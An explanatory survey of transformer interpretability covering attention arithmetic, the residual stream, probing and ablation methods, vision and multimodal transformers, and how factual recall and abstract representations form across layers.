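# Interpreting the Internal Computation of Transformers

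## What does it mean to interpret a transformer's internal computation?

A transformer is a type of neural network, a very large arithmetic formula whose constants come from training on data. Its distinctive part is attention, an operation that moves information between different places in the input. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation. It is now the standard architecture for the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, and engineers also use it widely for images. Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained network gets from its input to its output. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every number in it, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

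### From a phrase to a score for the next token

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the phrase "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. If the program appends "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

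A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an interactive tool that runs the small language model GPT-2, "Data visualization empowers" splits into "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". Common English words are usually one token each, so "So long and thanks for" makes five. Words in other languages split into more pieces. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. In a transformer for images, a token can be a small patch of the picture.

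The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector), in a table. Jurafsky and Martin print a 50-number example that begins 0.2638, −0.3183, −1.095. Nobody can tell by looking at it which word it belongs to. Working models use much longer lists. The course notes *Transformers* work through the sizes in OpenAI's GPT-3, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses 12,288 numbers for each one, so the lookup table alone holds about 618 million numbers.

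Researchers often find that a property of the text, such as its language, corresponds to a direction among the model's internal vectors. A vector with two entries can be drawn as an arrow on paper, and a vector with 12,288 entries is an arrow in a space with too many dimensions to draw. A vector's direction is where its arrow points, regardless of length. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. When one of the vectors has length one, the dot product measures how far the other extends in its direction. For example, the dot product of (3, 4) with (0.6, 0.8), which has length one and points the same way, is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, the full length of (3, 4). The dot product of (3, 4) with (−0.8, 0.6), which also has length one but is at right angles to it, is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0.

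The five embeddings pass through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more according to the 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. Every layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feedforward network). Attention brings information from earlier positions into the current one, so the vector at "for" can reflect "thanks" and "long" as well. The MLP then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector already at that position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

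An MLP consists of neurons, and one neuron does very little. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe neuron number *j* as a pair of vectors, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. If $x$ is the vector arriving at the MLP, then, leaving out some additive constants,

$$s_j = \sigma(x \cdot k_j), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j s_j v_j .$$

The neuron takes the dot product of $x$ with its key and applies a function σ, which in the original transformer replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, $s_j$, measures how strongly the neuron is active. The MLP multiplies the neuron's value vector by $s_j$ and adds the product to its output. The original transformer used vectors of 512 numbers and 2,048 neurons in each layer.

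After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the vector at the final position, here "for", with a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33, so their logits differ by ln(0.44/0.33), or about 0.29. Explaining why the model prefers "all" to "the" means explaining what produced that difference.

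### Weights, activations and training

The embedding table, the keys and the values are weights, which are learned in training and then stay the same for every input. The vectors at each position and the neuron strengths $s_j$ are activations, which the network computes anew for each input. Changing "thanks" to "sorry" in the input changes the activations from that position onward but leaves the weights the same.

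Training begins with weights that are more or less random. The training program feeds the model a stretch of real text, reads off the probability the model gave to the token that in fact came next, and computes a penalty, the loss, equal to minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the next word was "all", at 0.44, the loss is 0.82. If it was "that", at 0.08, the loss is 2.53. The program then calculates, for each weight $w$, how the loss $L$ would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

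$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, and its training text ran to more than 15 trillion tokens. Developers then train the model further on instructions, on human preferences between answers, and on problems with checkable solutions. Those stages adjust the weights again.

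### Why researchers call the network opaque

Zhang and colleagues describe the decision-making of large language models as largely opaque, and Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, use the older phrase "black boxes". Both descriptions mean that someone can have full access to a model's workings without understanding why it gives an output. Some companies keep their models' weights private, but their own developers face the same difficulty as a stranger who downloads a published model.

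The gap comes from how transformers are trained. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct token. Nothing in gradient descent reserves a neuron for a topic or favours weights that a person could read. No programmer chose the weights, so there is no one to ask what they do and no documentation to consult. The model's size makes interpretation slower, but it is only part of the difficulty. A person could calculate a single neuron's activation by hand, get 0.7, and still not know what that value represents.

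By comparison, a program that a person wrote can be easy to interpret. *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, a university lecture (Mueller, 2026), shows a toy program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. It labels a review positive if it contains "great", "good" or "love", negative if it contains "bad", "worst" or "hate", and positive otherwise. It wrongly labels "Atrocious pacing." positive because none of the six words occurs and the last rule applies. A reader can see both why this happens and how to fix it, because the rules use terms that the writer and reader already understand, and the machine executes the same text that the reader sees. Expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, also worked from if-then rules that people had written.

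### What counts as an interpretation

Jurafsky and Martin describe interpretability as uncovering a model's internal linguistic structures or its computation. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) acknowledge that the field has no universally accepted definitions. They distinguish explainability, which concerns why a system produced an output, from interpretability, which concerns how the system works inside. They focus mainly on mechanistic interpretability, the branch in which researchers try to turn a network's inner computations into algorithms a person can understand. They cite Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which means recovering something like readable source code from machine instructions.

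The comparison with a compiled program is good, but it assumes a lot, because a trained network never had the human-written source code that an engineer knows once existed for the program. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as guided by a belief that a human-understandable description exists, and adds that its researchers share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat an interpretation as a short algorithm that explains a model's decisions on a given task, and observe that nobody has said precisely what makes one valid. They avoid this problem by asking whether two models share an interpretation without first writing it down. For most work the missing definition remains a practical nuisance, since two teams can describe the same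 network differently and have no agreed test to decide between them. At a minimum, researchers ask that an explanation be faithful, meaning that it describes what the network computed and doesn't just sound plausible.

Testing a model's behaviour cannot supply this. Mueller illustrates the point with three sentiment classifiers, the first being the keyword program above. All three classify "The movie was great." and "I hated it." correctly, but the keyword program gets "Atrocious pacing." wrong. The second classifier has fuller lists of positive and negative words, and answers positive when a sentence has at least as many positive words as negative ones. It classifies "Atrocious pacing." correctly but fails on "It wasn't great." The third gets all of these sentences right, but its correct answers don't determine which rule it uses. Each test eliminates some rules, but any finite set of tests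 leaves many that disagree on untested sentences.

A model's written reasoning is also indirect evidence. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate this text token by token like any other output, so researchers need to check in each case whether it matches the internal computation. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reports one such check, on arithmetic problems in which the answer depends on an intermediate value, b. The researchers replaced the model's internal state at a chosen position, from layer 12 on, with the state from a different problem. In a preliminary run of 40 pairs, the swap never changed the b that the model went on to write. The chain restates the equation for b, and the model computes b from that restated text, so in this setting the model does use the written steps to calculate b. The swap could not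 show whether the model had also computed b earlier, because replacing an early value that the model then ignored would also have left the written b unchanged in all 40 pairs.

### Variables and algorithms, observation and intervention, one answer and the whole model

Finding what information a network stores is different from finding how it computes with that information. Suppose a model answers (3 + 4) × 2, and a researcher finds an activation that tracks the intermediate result, 7. The researcher has found a variable, but to understand the algorithm they must still find how the weights produced 7 from 3 and 4, and how later layers doubled it. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) shows that when the language model Qwen compares two numbers, it first represents them along a curved shape in activation space, but the comparison uses only the structure along a single straight direction.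 A researcher could therefore map the curve perfectly and still get the algorithm wrong. The paper uses the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which distinguish what a system computes, which variables and steps it uses, and which physical parts carry them out, the level on which much interpretability research has concentrated.

Observation and intervention also support different claims. In observation, a researcher looks for patterns in a network's activations without changing them, often by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that this is far from enough to show that the network uses the information. Language models encode grammatical properties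 that their training task does not require, and a probe's accuracy does not always reflect how much the model's behaviour depends on the property. Similarly, experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorize it.

A researcher intervenes by changing a component's activation, letting the rest of the computation run, and measuring the difference in the output. The researcher may set the activation to zero (ablation) or replace it with its value from another input (activation patching). A difference shows that the output depends on that component, which observation alone can't establish, but it doesn't show what the component does. Hu and colleagues point to experiments on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song immediately, while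 permanent damage to the region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream. Transformers present a related difficulty. When a researcher ablates part of an attention layer, later components can partly compensate, so the measured effect mixes the component's contribution with the response of everything after it. The replacement value also matters. Mueller warns that zero has no inherent meaning for an activation and suggests using the component's average value over a dataset instead.

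Explanations also differ in scope. Some account for one answer and others for the whole model, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call local and global explanations. LIME, a popular explanation method, is strictly local. Sawant and Krejčí describe how it makes small changes to one input and fits a simple linear formula to the model's responses around that one prediction. The distinction matters a great deal for a transformer but hardly at all for the keyword program, because a reader can take in all of the program's rules in a few seconds. Most mechanistic studies fall between local and global, explaining one narrow task in one model, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka judge that these explanations do not yet provide an understanding of a whole network. A faithful explanation of a single answer can prove that a model used a certain rule to produce it, but to prove that the model never uses the rule, a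 researcher would have to account for every input on which it might.

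## How does attention work, and why does it suit any kind of data?

Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information from one position to another. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, and a single head is simple enough to compute by hand.

### One attention head, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) defined the form of attention that transformers use. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to produce three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the query as what a position seeks, the key as what it offers and the value as the information it passes on. These descriptions are good mnemonics, but a trained query may not have a meaning that a person could put into words.

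To update position $i$, the head computes

$$e_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(e_{im})}, \qquad r_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The head scores every position $j$ by a dot product, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. Suppose there are three tokens, the keys have two entries, and the query at the third position is (1, 0):

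| Position | Key | Dot product with (1, 0) | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.40 | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | (0, 10) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.40 | (5, 5) |

The output is 0.40 × (10, 0) + 0.20 × (0, 10) + 0.40 × (5, 5) = (6, 4). The second position still contributes a fifth of the mixture, even though its key is at right angles to the query, because softmax gives every finite score a weight above zero. A longer query puts more of the weight on the positions with the highest scores. With (10, 0) in place of (1, 0), the second position's weight falls to about 0.0004. The table of weights for every pair of positions is the head's attention pattern, and researchers say that a position "attends to" the positions it gives large weights.

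The division by √$d_k$ matters more in real models than in this example. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two 64-entry vectors has variance 64, so its typical size is 8. When two scores differ by 8, one weight is about 3,000 times the other. Small changes to the scores then barely change the weights, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the resulting tiny gradients were hindering training. Dividing by √64 reduces the typical size of a score to about 1.

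A language model also needs a causal mask, because it trains by predicting the next token, which would be trivial if a position could copy from the one after it. The head therefore replaces the score of every later position with −∞, whose exponential is zero. If the query (1, 0) belonged to the second token instead of the third, the mask would remove position 3, the other weights would become 0.67 and 0.33, and the output would be (6.7, 3.3).

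The previous section also used "key" and "value" to describe the neurons of an MLP, and the two parts of a layer do work similarly. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes both as computing scores, turning the scores into weights, and adding up values using those weights. An MLP's keys and values are fixed parameters, while an attention head computes new ones from each input, one pair per position.

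### Many heads and one running total

A weighted average loses information, because many different sets of values would also have produced (6, 4) and later layers can't recover which one did. Vaswani and colleagues reduced this problem by running eight heads in parallel in each layer. Each head had its own three matrices and used vectors of 64 entries, an eighth of the model's 512. They joined the eight results end to end and multiplied the combined vector by an output matrix.

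Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own slice $W_O$ of the output matrix and adding up the results. The joined form runs faster, but the sum is easier to analyse because it shows that each head in a layer works independently of the others and adds its own vector to the residual stream.

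The residual stream at any position is therefore the original embedding plus the output of every earlier head and MLP. The stream itself does no processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that encodes little more than the current token at the first layer and holds the model's prediction in readable form by the last. A head with 64-entry vectors can write to only a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions, so two heads can use separate parts and not interfere. Whatever a head writes stays in the stream until a later component adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues found hints of heads and neurons that do this. Space is still scarce, since Elhage and colleagues calculate that in a 50-layer model with MLPs of the usual size, the neurons before layer 25 outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1.

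Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can split any later head's score into shares, one for each component that wrote to the stream. Chen and colleagues tested whether these shares predict how much each component matters in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. They removed one component's contribution at a time from what later attention layers or later MLPs read, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, the ranking of components by share agreed closely with their ranking by how much their removal hurt prediction, with correlations of 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs.

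### Where a head looks and what it copies

The matrices in a head always work in pairs. Written out in full, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ (before scaling) and the head's addition to the stream at position $i$ are

$$x_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top} W_K)\,x_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j a_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j .$$

Elhage and colleagues call the computations built around these products the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines which positions the head draws from, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from them and in what form it writes the copy. The query affects the head's output only through the weights $a_{ij}$.

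"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to justify analysing where attention looks separately from what information it moves. The model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed. If the model has attention layers but no MLPs, and we ignore a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity comes from computing where to look.

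The split also explains a kind of mistake that one-layer models make. Suppose a head helps the model complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK part makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV part makes "keep" raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The same head must then also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV part acts only on "keep" and not on the word doing the attending. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights. Deeper models are harder to analyze because their heads work on vectors that earlier heads have already altered. This is also how "induction heads", which continue repeated patterns, arise. Elhage and colleagues left out MLPs, which they had much less success in analyzing.

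### Why the same formula works on any data

Swapping the first and third rows of the table above leaves the output at (6, 4), because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Without a mask or other information about position, attention treats its input as an unordered collection of vectors. Shuffling the tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way, so the transformer couldn't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

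This weakness in handling language also makes attention general. A convolutional network, the standard design for images before transformers, applies the same small filters to neighbouring pixels across the whole picture, so it is designed for data on a grid where nearby points are related. A recurrent network, the earlier standard for text, is designed for ordered sequences. Attention requires only that its input be a set of vectors, whatever they describe, and in this sense it is data-agnostic.

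Engineers then supply the order separately. Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a vector that depends only on the token's position, made of sines and cosines:

$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\!\left(pos/10000^{2i/d}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\!\left(pos/10000^{2i/d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the embedding. Each pair of entries behaves like a clock hand turning at its own speed, from one turn every 6 or so tokens to one every 63,000. Moving along by a fixed number of tokens turns each hand by a fixed angle, which they hoped would make relative distances easy to learn. Position vectors that the model learned in training worked almost equally well. A causal mask also reveals some order, since the first token can draw only on itself and the tenth on ten positions. For a new kind of data, an engineer has to decide how to cut it into tokens and what counts as a position,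 and can leave the attention formula alone.

### Evidence from images, sound and robots

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied a transformer to pictures with very few changes. Its Vision Transformer cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, multiplies the colour values in each patch by the same matrix to get an embedding, and adds a learned position vector. After pre-training on 303 million labelled images, it classified 88.55% of the ImageNet test pictures correctly. The best competing convolutional networks scored 87.5% and 88.5%, and took about four to five times as much computing time to train.

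The results depended on the amount of training data. With only ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, Vision Transformers did worse than convolutional networks, and a large Vision Transformer scored 76.5% while a smaller one scored 77.9%. With the 303 million images, the large one reached 87.1% and the smaller one 84.2%. A transformer has to learn from examples the useful assumptions about pictures that are built into a convolutional network.

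The Vision Transformer still groups neighbouring pixels before attention begins. Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues (2021), in *Perceiver*, removed that step. Comparing all 50,176 pixels of an image with each other would take 2.5 billion dot products per head, so they took the queries from a set of 512 learned vectors and only the keys and values from the pixels, which needs about 26 million. An ordinary transformer then processes the 512 results. To test how much each design relied on the grid, they tagged every pixel with its coordinates and then scrambled all the images in the same fixed way:

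| Network | Normal ImageNet | Scrambled ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 73.5% | 39.4% |
| Vision Transformer | 76.7% | 61.7% |
| Perceiver | 78.0% | 78.0% |

The Perceiver's score had to stay the same, because scrambling does not affect attention without a mask. The score itself is more informative, because a network with no built-in grid reached 78.0%, slightly above the published 77.6% for ResNet-50. The Perceiver also classified sounds, video and clouds of 3D points with almost the same architecture. It came close to the best systems on sound and video, but scored 85.7% on the 3D points, compared with 91.9% for a specialised network.

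*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) went further and used one set of weights for every task. Its model, Gato, has 1.2 billion weights and trained on 604 tasks, including chat, image captions, Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Text becomes integers below 32,000. Each continuous measurement, such as the torque on a joint, falls into one of 1,024 bins numbered from 32,000 upwards, so words and torques share one vocabulary. On more than 450 of the tasks, Gato scored over half as well as the specialist system for that task, on a scale where random play scores zero. Gato learned its control tasks by imitating recordings of those specialists, so the result shows that one network can hold many skills but is weaker evidence that it could have discovered them. It also doesn't show whether the skills share any internal computation.

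*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) made a more ambitious claim. It suggested that learning language produces machinery useful for almost anything. The researchers took GPT-2, already trained on text, and froze all its attention and MLP weights. For each new task they trained only the input and output layers, the position vectors and the normalisation settings, about 0.086% of the model for one image task. On seven tasks, from remembering strings of bits to classifying protein folds, the frozen model did about as well as transformers trained fully on the task.

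In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) traced the tie to the learning rate, the size of the steps in gradient descent. The earlier team had used a single rate for nearly all tasks, and it happened to be just below the point where fully trained models break down. Rothermel's team reran four of the tasks with a wide range of rates and chose the best for each model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, the frozen language model then scored 66.3% and a transformer trained from scratch scored 77.8%. On ListOps, which consists of nested arithmetic-like expressions, the scores were 46.1% and 57.6%.

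Part of the original finding held up, since frozen GPT-2 still beat a frozen transformer with random weights on all four tasks, for example by 66.3% to 61.8% on CIFAR-10. Learning language leaves something reusable in the weights, but falls far short of making them suit every kind of data. The case for generality therefore rests more on the architecture, which can learn many kinds of data, than on any one set of trained weights.

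Models that accept both text and pictures generally work as Gato does, turning patches of the picture into vectors of the width the transformer uses and processing them in one sequence with the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines one of these models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a lens that turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The lists included words showing that the model had recognised a face in an image, and others naming the biological function of a protein given as a raw sequence. In both cases the residual stream held a concept in a form that the same lens could read as words.

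### The assumptions that remain

Working systems include parts designed for particular kinds of data, even though the attention formula itself may not depend on the kind. Gato passes image patches through a small convolutional network before they reach the transformer. Jaegle and colleagues acknowledge that the Perceiver uses position codes designed for each type of data, as well as training tricks specific to each, such as altering the colours of videos. When they replaced its coordinate-based codes with learned ones that had no built-in information about the grid, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.0% to 70.9%. They also had to use a simpler version of the network, so the codes may not account for the whole drop. Position codes mattered less to the Vision Transformer. In a test with five labelled examples of each category, it scored 61.4% without them and 64.2% with them, perhaps because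 each patch already preserves the arrangement of its 256 pixels.

Cutting data into tokens can also destroy information. Rothermel and colleagues found that the ListOps software used in the earlier study had deleted every closing bracket and cut all sequences to 512 tokens, although some ran to 2,000. The model could not have solved the long problems, because it never received the necessary symbols. Less drastic choices also affect the weights. Many tokenisers treat " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that partly specialise in handling this split. At "R", they attend back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the score of "alph". Someone who didn't know how the tokeniser worked would struggle to explain such a head.

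### Parallel across positions, serial across layers

A recurrent network computes its state at each token from its state at the previous one, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps. An attention layer processes all 1,000 positions at once. In training, a single pass produces a prediction at every position, because the mask keeps the token being predicted out of the computation at that position. This suits modern chips, which do many multiplications simultaneously, and is a large part of why developers could train transformers on so much text. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, reaching a million pairs for 1,000 tokens.

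The layers still have to run in order, since each one needs the output of the one before. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so information in a single pass goes through at most 96 rounds of attention and MLP, however long or difficult the input. To evaluate the ListOps expression [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0], a person would first reduce the inner bracket to 2 and then take the largest of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is 4. Each extra level of nesting adds another step that depends on the last. Parallel methods can shorten this chain, but a transformer's number of layers stays fixed as the nesting gets deeper.

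Merrill and Sabharwal made this limitation precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). Their theorem covers transformers whose numerical precision, in bits, is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. In one pass, such a transformer can solve only problems in the class logspace-uniform TC⁰. Circuits of constant depth can solve these problems with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input length. A gate in these circuits may check whether most of its inputs are 1. "Logspace-uniform" means that one program with very little memory can construct the circuit for every input length. Merrill and Sabharwal expect similar restrictions on any architecture parallel enough to train at massive scale.

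The theorem depends on no unproved assumption, but naming a problem outside TC⁰ is harder. A standard candidate is evaluating logical formulas with unlimited nesting, which lies outside TC⁰ only if TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. Whether it is smaller was an open question when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote.

A model that writes out intermediate steps escapes the bound because it makes many passes. Once it has written that [MIN 2 3] is 2, the token "2" enters the first layer and the whole stack can work on it. With 50 written tokens, a chain of dependent steps can be up to 50 times as long as in one pass, and the number of tokens can grow with the problem. Written steps can therefore be part of the computation, as they were in the arithmetic experiment described earlier. Within a pass, information only moves upward through the layers, so a written token is the only route from the last layer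 back to the first. The route is narrow, since a choice among GPT-3's 50,257 tokens carries at most 16 bits, while the vector it came from has 12,288 numbers.

### Why the source code doesn't reveal what a head does

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and the same few lines of code run all 144. Someone reading that code could learn the procedure in the worked example above, but not what any particular head is for. The heads differ in their trained matrices, and a head's output depends on both its matrices and the vectors that reach it. An earlier team used experiments on activations to identify the head roles that Chen and colleagues use as a test case, such as "Name Mover" heads, which copy a person's name to the output.

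In Vision Transformers too, attention heads that run identical code take on different roles, depending on what the rest of the system already does. In the lowest layers, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found some heads that draw on most of the image and others that draw only on nearby patches, much like the filters of a convolutional network. When they put a convolutional network in front of the transformer, the strongly local heads became less common.

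Researchers can learn a good deal about the smallest models from the weights alone. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices of a one-layer model to get a table for each head, showing how much attending to a given token raises the score of each possible next token. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, raising the score of the token they attended to or of similar ones. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a large database, because they understand the algorithm fully but the contents are far too much for a person to keep in mind.

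## How do abstract representations arise from layer to layer?

The token "Jordan" has the same embedding in a language model whether the text is about a basketball player, a country or a river. Several layers later, the vector at that position can encode the player's sport. This change happens gradually, as attention heads and MLPs in successive layers add information to the residual stream that the token alone doesn't provide. Factual recall is one of the cases researchers have traced most closely.

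### Recalling a fact

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B completes phrases such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They used the names of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model already identified correctly. Many people are called Michael or Jordan, so the model has to combine the two names to identify the player.

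Attention combines the tokens of an athlete's name in the first two layers. Heads at "Jordan" attend to "Michael" and add a transformed copy of its embedding to the residual stream. For two-token names, researchers could replace this stage with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, and lose only a little accuracy. The sum identifies the player, but a linear classifier can't yet read the sport from it reliably. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then add stored information about the player. By layer 6, a linear classifier applied to the vector at the surname picks the right sport for about 90% of the athletes. It works almost as well when the input is only the athlete's name, so the model retrieves the sport even without a prompt that requires it.

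A few heads at "of" attend back to "Jordan" and carry the sport to the output. The most important is head 20 in layer 16. The team multiplied its OV matrices by the output vectors for the three sports to get a formula that scores the sports directly from the vector at "Jordan". Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with this formula still gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes. The team could not explain how the MLP neurons in layers 2 to 6 store the facts. There may be little to explain, because no general rule connects names to sports and the model has to memorise each pair.

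In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) had found the same sequence across about 1,200 varied facts in each of two older models. They converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were words associated with the subject on Wikipedia. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention layers instead of the MLPs cut it by less than 30%.

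The later heads also have to select the right fact. When the correct answer ranked first in an attention layer's output, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that this selection involves several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up. Some heads raise the scores of facts about Jordan whether or not the prompt asks for them, and others raise the scores of sports in general, so "basketball" scores highest because it gets both increases.

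Later work makes it harder to say where a fact is stored. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the importance of early MLPs in GPT models but found that early attention layers contributed more in models based on Qwen. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that a model needs to process a name such as "Angela Merkel" and still give her mother tongue. They replaced the activations in all the other layers with activations from a prompt about a different person. The layers in these sets were not all consecutive in a third of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 79% for Qwen3 8B. For about 80% of the facts, the search found a second set, usually deeper, that also worked. Hochman and colleagues caution that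 the model may never use these second sets in an ordinary run. But their existence could explain why researchers can often edit a fact in layers other than the ones where their methods locate it.

### Stages by depth

Other tasks follow a similar order. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that language models first assemble words from tokens, then build up features, turn those features into predictions, and finally sharpen the probabilities. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones. Deleting the first layer ruined the output, but the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy after most other changes. The middle layers therefore can't each depend on the exact output of the layer before. Lad and colleagues also acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy.

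We know the most about how words are assembled. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as single tokens and split them in two. Given "po" and "or", the model produces a vector late in the network that closely matches the one for the intact word "poor". It does badly with "err" and "or". When the researchers took the layer 1 attention output at "or" in "poor" and put it into the run on "error", the late vector moved towards "poor". Over about 6,400 such pairs, the swap closed 53% of the gap. In pairs that shared the first piece and differed in the second, swapping the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while swapping the MLP's output closed 53%. Attention brings in a signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there, much as Pythia does with "Michael" and "Jordan". In all twelve models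 studied, most of this assembly happened in the first 6–30% of the layers.

An experiment in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests whether each layer represents a token's abstract role or whether that token is the answer. The model sees one example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and then has to complete a new triple from its first two tokens. In ABA the answer is the token in role A, and in ABB it is the token in role B. The researchers trained a probe on ABA trials to detect which token was the answer, then applied it to ABB trials, and vice versa. In layers 0 to 4, the probe always picked the token whose role had been the answer in training, which was wrong under the new rule. From layer 7 onwards, it always picked the right token. So the early layers represent each token's role, and the later layers represent which token is the answer.

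Larger models also have their most abstract content in the middle layers. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that middle layers of Qwen3 represent rules in a form that depends less on the particular words. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens used in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives mostly unreadable lists of tokens in the first third of the layers. In later layers, while the model counts to five, the lists include "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. In the last few layers, the lists show the next token instead.

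### Concepts shared between languages

If the middle layers represent meaning more than wording, a sentence and its translation should produce similar activations there. Wendler and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). They gave the model translation prompts, for example from the French "fleur" to the Chinese "花", and read each layer's vector with a lens. In the middle layers, the English word "flower" scored higher than the Chinese answer, which scored higher only near the end. The model may translate through English, but Wendler and colleagues preferred the explanation that the middle layers hold concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. The experiment can't settle which explanation is right, because a lens can only describe a vector in tokens.

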